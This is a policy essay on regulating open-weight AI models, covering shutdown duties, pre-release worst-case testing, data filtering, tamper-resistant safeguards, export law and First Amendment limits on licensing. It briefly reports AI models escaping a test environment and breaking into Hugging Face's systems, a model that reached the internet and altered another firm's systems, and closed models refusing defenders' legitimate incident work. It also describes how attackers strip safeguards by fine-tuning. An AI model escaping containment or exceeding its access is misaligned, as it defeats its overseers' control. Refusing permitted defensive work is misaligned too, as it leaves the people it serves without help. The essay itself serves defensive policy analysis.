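An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, went further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train, and developers needed this ability before training began. Open-source developers objected that an early draft seemed to make them responsible for copies on other people's machines, which would have made publication practically impossible. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed it so that in the final text a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training, the model and its derivatives only where the developer controlled them.

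Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 for a different reason. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. But the change to the shutdown clause shows how hard it is to write a shutdown duty. A duty that covers every copy amounts to a ban on publishing weights, but if it covers only the developer's copies, an open-weight developer can comply in full while the model keeps running elsewhere. To compensate, SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care before release that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or enable critical harm.

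### Duties that get harder and duties that become impossible

The table covers duties from the AI Act and its Code, the two state laws and, for comparison, the vetoed bill.

| Duty | Who performs it for a hosted model | Who could perform it after publication | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary (AI Act) | Developer | Developer | In full, apart from the open-source exemption |
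| Safety framework and release report (SB 53, RAISE) | Developer | Developer | In full |
| Testing and risk assessment (AI Act) | Developer | Developer for its own copy and known derivatives; outside researchers | In part |
| Mitigation by filtering or patching (AI Act) | Developer | Whoever runs each copy; the developer can supply tools and corrected versions | In part |
| Monitoring after release (Code) | Developer, using its own records and public sources | Developer, using public sources; inference providers for their own customers | In part |
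| Incident reports (AI Act, SB 53, RAISE) | Developer | Developer, once it learns of an incident | In part |
| Protecting the weights from theft (AI Act, SB 53) | Developer | Nobody | Not at all |
| Restriction or withdrawal (AI Act) | Developer | Developer for its own downloads and service; repositories and inference providers for theirs | In part |
| Recall that reaches every copy (AI Act, on the strict reading) | Developer | Nobody; each holder could delete only their own copy | Not at all |
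| Full shutdown (SB 1047, vetoed) | Developer | Developer, for the copies it controls | In part |

Where a duty has only become harder, regulators can specify what a developer must do to meet it. They could set which public sources it must search for incidents and how often, or how many popular derivatives it must test. These tasks cost money, but a company can do them. Moonshot cannot recall a file from somebody it cannot identify, however much it spends, so a regulator that wants the same protection has to get it before release or from other people.

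Duties that survive only in part can also give a false impression of safety. If a host with good records reports no serious incidents, that is some evidence that few occurred. An open-weight developer could honestly report the same after a year of serious misuse because nobody had told it about the misuse.

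## What can a developer be required to test and build in before release?

Any protection that must reach every copy of a model has to be in place before the developer publishes the weights, including protection against dangers nobody has found yet. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety to publish a model than to host it.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a dangerous capability will come to light after release. If the developer hosts the model and stops it after one month, the expected exposure is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 months. If the weights are public and people use them for 24 months, it is 0.02 × 24 = 0.48 months. To lower that to 0.02 months, the developer would have to reduce the chance from 2% to about 0.08%, or roughly one in 1,200.

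The calculation counts months of exposure rather than harm. A host can also watch for misuse during its one month, so the difference in harm may be larger than the difference in exposure. However, few people may still be using the model after a year, and its benefits last as long as its risks. But if a developer hosts a model for longer than necessary, it loses only some of the benefits and can correct the mistake by publishing. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should hold back a model at a lower level of capability if it plans to publish the model than if it plans to host it. They leave how much lower to judgement.

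### Worst-case testing of gpt-oss

Ordinary safety tests measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. For open-weight models, this misses the main problem, which is that someone can remove the refusals by modifying the model. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* reports that people have deliberately removed the safeguards from 7,000 models.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b before the company released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods. One version almost never refused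 a dangerous request, and others were trained further to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI kept all of these versions private. The researchers left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they thought gpt-oss was too far from a high level of that ability for extra training to matter.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability in either field, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. A model with High capability in biology gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the first question, OpenAI compared its modified versions with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below High. For the second, it compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528,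 Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of knowledge that experts rarely write down, but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's three other biology tests. It also scored below the 54% expert baseline on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. A similar test used 52 procedures that scientists wrote out from their own work and that nobody could look up online. On that test, gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models even before the extra training. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the biology version did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528.

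Extra training in hacking made little difference. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. It then did slightly better than the original on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still did worse than o3. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network exercises without hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon, which practice at hacking did not fix. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on software running on their own computer, but on a live system somebody would probably notice.

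OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, and the company published the weights.

### What the test could not show

Wallace and colleagues could not rule out that a better attacker would have got further. They acknowledge that their specialist training data was fairly small and that they gave the model only simple tools. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes its own attacks on models as giving a lower bound on the worst case, since other methods might work better. Methods will also improve over the years that people have the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore claim too much when they suggest that tests of this kind give an upper bound on what a modifier could extract.

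OpenAI asked outside reviewers to look for weaknesses while there was still time to fix them. One reviewer, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI adopted nine. Among other things, it corrected a test that had overstated the models' performance and added training data closer to the skill the test measured. The review had a narrow scope. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement.

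METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published its criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not whether they justify the conclusion.

OpenAI also left out both attackers and well-intentioned organisations that have more resources than it had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the result. An attacker could start from the published version and skip the expensive retraining.

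If a regulator has the power to require tests, it could write a duty that avoids some of these problems. It could specify the attacker's budget and require the developer to set its thresholds before testing, show them to outside reviewers and publish the results. It could also require a test of how far a well-funded company could develop the model. Outsiders could then judge how thoroughly the developer had tested the model and whether it had kept to its own thresholds, though the tests would not prove the model safe.

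Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. They ran such tests on two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Removing the safeguards increased dangerous capability more in larger models, so tests that leave the safeguards on are more misleading for those models.

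*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four practices for addressing risks that tests designed for hosted models miss. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Test results do not settle whether to publish. The framework that Tse and colleagues produced for Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026 sets out one way to decide. A developer considers four dimensions together:

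| Dimension | What the developer assesses | What publication changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight | People can use it anywhere, including places with no oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | Which of the model's abilities make harm possible | The developer must consider the most that a well-resourced modifier could get out of the model |
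| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders get the model too, and can adapt it |

The release becomes unacceptable when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year might therefore be acceptable the next if defences improve.

Tse and colleagues divide threat sources into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They note that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, after which ordinary users need no special skill. A developer therefore can't rely much on a modification being difficult, because only one group has to manage it.

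The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody modifies the model for harm, so the developer can publish the weights. A yellow-zone model needs extra safeguards and a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or a hosted service while the developer decides about the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a model may turn out, after publication, to belong in the red zone. The developer can no longer withdraw it at that point, so the wider ecosystem has to respond.

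This limits what staged release can achieve. The restrictions that make a yellow-zone model tolerable end when the developer publishes the weights, so the model should meet the green-zone standard by then. Staged release works as a safety measure if the developer uses the time to test whether the model meets that standard and is prepared to keep it hosted if it does not. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose tiered release, in which developers share more capable models under conditions that depend on demonstrated safety and the context.

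The framework relies on overall judgement instead of a score for each dimension, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. A company that wants to publish will also be tempted to choose the green zone. Z.AI helped write the framework and publishes some of the most capable open weights. Its involvement is a good sign that developers could accept these rules, but it also makes independent checks on how developers apply them more important.

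### Marginal risk

Developers often defend a release by arguing that similar models are already available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one gives little protection and deprives honest users of its benefits.

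Wallace and colleagues used this reasoning for gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI was about to release. The researchers had strengthened only gpt-oss, so the comparison understated what an attacker could do with the other models and probably overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

The main objection is that small increases accumulate. Suppose a regulator approves any model that scores no more than two points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous capability. If developers use the full allowance five times a year, each release raises the baseline for the next, and the best open-weight model gains 20 points in two years without any release breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. Tse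 and colleagues want periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

A fixed ceiling would stop the accumulation as long as everyone observed it. Once a developer in another country publishes a model above the ceiling, withholding a similar one prevents less harm, which strengthens the argument from marginal risk again. Even then, a second model with the same score may add risk if it is cheaper to run or easier to modify. For example, IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was comparable in ability to the leading models, with fewer parameters and at a lower cost.

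The result also depends on whether the baseline includes hosted models. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a release with proprietary models as well as existing tools, and they want the most intensive checks for open-weight models that are more capable than the best hosted ones. But comparing an open-weight model with a hosted model that has the same score understates the open-weight model's marginal risk, unless the comparison accounts for the host's ability to monitor its model and switch it off.

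### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at hacking, as a hosted model but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and planned to spend two weeks testing it and strengthening its safeguards. According to 杨's *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (2026), the aim was to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence.

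Z.AI had built the new version on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from later training. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI's model card as placing the largest gains "further up the exploitation chain", which means turning a flaw into a working attack. The card also acknowledged that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than Z.AI expected. The scores below are the developer's own, as KIberblick and news.baeke.info (2026) give them:

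| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Hosted model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | Claude Fable 5: 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0 |
| ExploitGym (tasks completed in two hours) | 29 | 105 | Claude Mythos 5: 181 |

GLM-5.3 was therefore as good as the leading hosted models at finding flaws but still well behind at exploiting them. Z.AI also said that GLM-5.3 was as good at reviewing code for vulnerabilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not opened to the public.

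Tse and colleagues present the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, in which vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the weights came last. But 杨 reports that all subscribers to Z.AI's coding plan could use the model from launch day, and that several other companies' coding platforms offered early access. The partners must have tested the model before the launch or while the public was already using it. Either way, Z.AI still controlled the service and could have closed it.

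Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, as promised. IT之家 reports that Z.AI had added the two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability. The licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning, and requires a security review only for very large companies that want to host the model for others. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted a warning on 17 August about open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills. It also contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

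It is hard to tell what the two weeks of extra work achieved. The model card released with the weights gave the same scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym as Z.AI had reported at launch. The work may have taught the model to refuse more requests without reducing its underlying skill, or Z.AI may not have repeated the tests. If the work only added refusals, someone modifying the model could remove them. A regulator could settle this by requiring test results from before and after the work, including results for a version with the refusals removed.

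The delay also gave defenders some time. Z.AI reported at launch that GLM-5.3 and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and that experts had checked them. The company had disclosed only 53, and the other 2,383 were still under embargo, kept secret while the software's maintainers worked on fixes. Anyone with the weights could search for the flaws that remained unfixed on 28 August. For a model like this, the number of important flaws fixed would be a better guide to when to publish than a set number of days.

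Researchers have kept finding new uses for GLM-5.3 since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report of 29 October in which the model turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Z.AI had already disclosed the model's general hacking ability, but this specific danger became public two months after the company's last chance to stop the release. Software companies can still reduce the danger by delivering updates faster.

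### How long should a model stay hosted?

The value of a hosted stage depends on how quickly people find problems. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 13 weeks to find on average, with the same chance of discovery each week. The probability of finding it within *t* weeks is 1 − e^(−*t*/13), which is about 14% for two weeks and 86% for 26 weeks. If the developer cancels publication when testers find the capability, expected exposure falls from 0.48 months in the earlier example to 0.41 months after two weeks of hosting and 0.06 months after 26 weeks.

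The 13-week average is an assumption. Testers may find an obvious danger in a day, and may never find one that depends on tools that do not exist yet. While the model is only hosted, the hospital that cannot send its data to Z.AI has to wait for the weights, and a competitor may publish a similar model. A two-week delay is short for discovering unknown dangers. It makes more sense when the developer already knows the danger and has a specific task to finish.

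### Filtering the training data

A developer also has to choose safeguards that will still work after the model is released. These have to be in the weights, and the simplest way to keep a dangerous skill out of the weights is not to train the model in it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats before training. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version of the filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. In the milder version, the researchers used a small AI classifier late in training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

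The researchers then used harmless questions as a proxy test for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered model, and no better than chance on one type. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning.

The researchers tested whether the effect of filtering would last by training the models on the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training (each step is one adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The effect of filtering also survived ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid the safeguard that the researchers used for comparison. This matters because many people who modify a model don't want to make it more dangerous but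 might do so by accident.

The protection that 10,000 steps gives depends on what an attacker finds difficult. The extra text was only about 1/1,800 the size of the original training text, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to obtain. The harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise. They do not know how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

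The experiment also used small models, much weaker than the leading ones, and tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. The researchers reduced this problem by adding a second safeguard after training, but no combination of safeguards they tried still worked when someone both trained the model further and supplied the information. This failure is less worrying where the information is easy to find, because a person could search for it without the model's help.

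Wallace and colleagues had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in its training data by about half, yet gpt-oss did as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. The two findings are compatible because a model can probably learn a fact from the half of the documents that remain, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of the relevant ones. A duty to filter would therefore achieve little if developers could meet it by removing an arbitrary share of the data. It would be better to require tests of what the finished model knows, before and after trying to teach it the removed material.

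Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, and they cite other research in which it did not reliably prevent general behaviour such as toxic language. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want models to keep. GLM-5.3's hacking ability also rose sharply through later training on an unchanged base model, so a developer would have to control what a model learns in those later stages too.

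### Tamper resistance

Developers would like to add lasting safeguards to models they have already trained, because training another from scratch is expensive. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented a method for this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reported that it was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks in their tests, and hoped it would help developers keep releasing open weights while meeting regulators' requirements.

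Later the same year, Qi, Wei and colleagues examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the paper found that the method struggled to resist further training and damaged the model's fluency and its abilities in unrelated areas. Tse and colleagues conclude from the critique that the way researchers test a safeguard can mislead reviewers into thinking it more durable than it is. A defence may withstand the attacks its designers anticipated but fail when the conditions change slightly.

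Newer defences have the same problem. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that designers had concentrated on attackers who retrain a model and neglected simpler, well-known ways of misusing it. When these were tried, the protected models' rate of harmful answers rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test.

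These results make it risky for a legal duty to treat tamper resistance as a property that a model either has or lacks. A more useful duty would require the developer to state which kinds of attack the safeguard withstood, how much computing power and data the testers used, and how the safeguard affected the model's other abilities. Outside testers should choose at least some of the attacks, because the designers may overlook the same weakness in the test that they overlooked in the defence.

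Weak safeguards still have some value. Tse and colleagues think that even a separate filter, which anyone can switch off, helps prevent accidental misuse and deter people with little skill. But a developer should not rely on such a safeguard to justify releasing a model that would be unacceptable without it, because one person who removes it can share the unprotected version with everyone else.

### Withholding part of a model

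A newer idea is to separate a dangerous capability from the rest of the model during training, so that the developer can leave it out of the published weights. Tse and colleagues describe recent work that puts selected capabilities into separate modules, so far only at small scale. A developer that wanted versions with and without advanced virology might have to train two models if it used filtering. With separable modules, it could train one, publish most of it, and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through a hosted service.

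Whether withholding a module will work for the most capable models depends on how cleanly the dangerous skill can be separated. Specialist knowledge of viruses may fit into a module, but much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming, so the published part would keep it. Someone might also retrain the published part to restore the missing capability, so that part would need the same worst-case tests as any other open-weight model. Even if it passed, the developer would have to protect the withheld module from theft for as long as it kept a copy, a continuing duty it could actually perform.

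## Can a government require approval before weights are published?

Once a model's weights are published, no single known party controls every copy, so a government that wants a say in the release needs it before then. It could require the developer to notify officials of a planned release, or require tests by the developer or an outside body. It could also impose a waiting period, during which officials examine the model and software companies fix flaws in their products that the model could exploit. Under any of these rules, the developer still decides whether to publish. A licensing system gives that decision to an authority, which judges each case, while a ban prohibits publication for a whole class of models.

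In practice these options overlap. A waiting period achieves little unless somebody can act on what the tests find, and a compulsory test becomes a licence if a bad result blocks the release. The length of the wait matters too. If a dangerous capability takes 13 weeks to find on average, as in the earlier example, a 30-day wait gives about a 28% chance of finding it and a 90-day wait gives about 63%. US officials have considered both waiting periods.

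### Export law and published material

The United States already licenses technology exports under its Export Administration Regulations, but the regulations largely don't cover published material. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology and software that has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including by posting it on a public website. If weights count as software or technology, a developer that puts them on Hugging Face for anyone to copy takes them outside the regulations.

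It is not entirely clear how the condition about dissemination applies to restrictive licences. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* says that Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement with high-revenue companies that resell access to the model. If an American developer used similar terms, a court might have to decide whether those terms restricted the spread of the weights or only the sale of a service.

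The exclusion has two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to produce a gun. The gun exception is the closer match to model weights because it covers files that people use mainly to make a machine do something. The Commerce Department could try to write a third exception for weights above some level of dangerous capability.

So far the US government has not required approval, and its first export controls on model weights exempted open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced those controls in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to send a closed model's weights to any country if its training had used more than 10^26 calculations. A company could therefore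 need a licence to send closed weights to a single foreign data centre, but not to publish an open-weight model worldwide. The Trump administration rescinded the rule.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. One plausible chokepoint is before the upload, when the exclusion for published software doesn't yet apply. The Bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as an article on the legal site Lawfare explains, but the June order against Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Bureau could send a similar letter to an American developer that had announced a release but not yet posted the files. The letter would have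 to arrive before the upload, and the developer could challenge it as a restriction on speech.

Restricting access to chips is another possible way to influence foreign developers, who may need American hardware to train their next model even though they don't need American permission to publish it. Such restrictions affect only what developers can build later, not weights that are already public.

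### The voluntary federal testing programme

In May 2026, the White House came close to requiring a 90-day review before release. *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, in The Next Web, describes a draft order that would have imposed the review and given the government formal authority to evaluate the most advanced models. President Trump rejected the draft on 21 May because he was concerned it could weaken America's lead in AI. The order he signed in early June instead invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a planned release. ComplexDiscovery notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

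Officials briefed companies on the details of the framework on 4 August but did not publish them. The framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to sources cited in Axios's *Scoop* (2026). It does not restrict open models already released, according to Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

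In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models covered as unknown. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. At the start of December 2026, the best available evidence is therefore still the August reporting, which puts open-weight models outside the programme. When Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, no published rule showed whether the company could have volunteered the model for review.

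The reported programme therefore leaves out the models for which a review before release matters most.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason for that plan to exempt the new model from the tests that apply to the old one.

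Testers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This addresses the common objection that testing is pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards that helped the model pass. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also remove safeguards from hosted models, for example by fine-tuning them. This reply is weak because a host can refuse to fine-tune a model or close the account of a customer who misuses the service.

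### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument about approval became a public dispute in July 2026, in the eleven days between Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 and the release of its weights. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Moonshot had already denied similar accusations, and several researchers doubted it would have had time to distill Fable. Reports also suggested that officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

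Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined within days, and the copy on Microsoft's site had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outsiders can find and fix more faults in open models, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also want customers to be able to control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

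An incident that same month supports their point about defence. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model from China during its response. By its account, the leading closed models from American companies refused to process the evidence because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker.

Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He said he had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely misusers. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation,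 and compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants tests to determine, in each case, whether an open-weight model adds to such a risk and whether its developer can reduce it.

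Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run downloaded models and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones. They disagree less than the tone of the dispute suggested, because the signatories endorse rigorous evaluation and Amodei rejects a ban. They differ on whether the government should act on test results or wait for a demonstrated harm. If it waits, it can still correct its policy for the next model, but the model that caused the harm will stay in circulation. Acting on test results will sometimes hold back a model that would have done no damage.

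Critics of Amodei's reply mostly worried about who would benefit. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He expects open weights to become basic infrastructure, as Linux did, and thinks restrictions would guarantee that people build it on non-American models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), found the security concerns credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

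The cost of compliance is a fair concern, though Amodei's exemption would partly address it. A company that can afford to train a model near the frontier can usually afford to test it, and the regulator could pay for independent tests of the few models above the threshold. This would work only if the threshold stayed high. In 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, similarly advised the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, although it did not recommend immediate restrictions.

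Amodei's statement leaves out what should happen when a model does badly in a review. MacCarthy thinks reviews are ineffective unless the government bans models that fail them. If the developer only had to publish its results, software companies and health authorities would at least have a warning. If a failure stopped the release, the government would be running a licensing system and would need a standard for refusing approval.

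### When should an authority refuse?

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, proposes such a standard. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, would let a government block a release only if it has clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
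- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, instead of shifting access to another country or channel?

He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparably systemic, and excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, but he thought one eventually would. Until then, he would allow publication by default and make each party responsible for what it controls, which for developers means testing and the decision to release.

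One advantage of the standard is that the government must show that a refusal would help. But "clear evidence" of a catastrophe may be hard to get before one happens, particularly if the developer has run few tests. Buytaert's rule therefore depends on a duty to test, because otherwise a developer could avoid refusal by not looking for the evidence. His first question also includes closed models in the baseline for marginal risk, which can understate the danger for the reason given earlier.

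The second question is partly about time. If the next developer is four months from publishing an equally dangerous model, blocking the first one delays the danger by four months. Software companies could fix many flaws in that time, so the delay might be well worth having if the model is good at hacking. It would be worth much less if the model helps people make biological weapons and Amodei is right that defences take years. A refusal would then need to last, which is possible only if other governments refuse too.

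### The First Amendment

An American licensing scheme would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission to speak. They have not settled whether publishing weights counts as speech.

The main precedents concern source code, the form in which programmers write software. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before posting an encryption program online. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that his source code was expression because programmers use code to communicate ideas to one another. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline for a final decision, and did not have to defend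 a refusal in court. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it, so it does not bind other judges.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it also recognised that code makes computers do things. It said the government may regulate this function if the rule passes "intermediate scrutiny", which requires it to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restrict no more speech than it needs to.

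People cannot read weights as they can source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function primarily as instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay on Lawfare instead treats language models as models of expressive activity and therefore as pure speech. Strict scrutiny would then apply, and the government would have to prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive rule would serve it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the middle position that a model's outputs are not well understood as one human communicating with another,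 but that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

Rozenshtein's distinction seems the stronger one for a developer who simply uploads a file, but it is weaker for researchers, who publish weights partly so that colleagues can study them, much as Bernstein published code. A court could protect publication for study and still allow a narrow rule aimed at the capabilities of the most dangerous models.

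Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the question is open but advises lawmakers to build speech protections into any licensing regime. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, and the *Bernstein* panel applied them to encryption. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, must go to court to block a film, and must bear the burden of proof there. The court must then rule promptly. For permits that do not depend on what the applicant wants to say, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) requires only clear standards and a route to judicial review.

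For weights, these protections would probably mean published thresholds for dangerous capability, written reasons for a refusal, and a deadline after which the developer may publish unless the government has gone to court. A judge would need a way to examine secret evidence, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could itself be dangerous. The developer could host the model in the meantime, which would reduce the harm from the delay.

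The deadline is the hardest part to adapt. If a film censor misses a deadline, the authorities can still act against later showings, but if a model regulator misses one, the weights can be published and never recalled. Lawmakers could allow more time than a censor gets and let a judge extend it when tests have found something specific, but an open-ended review would repeat the fault in the *Bernstein* rules. The current federal framework would do badly if Congress made it compulsory as it stands, because developers can't know whether they meet a standard that the government keeps secret.

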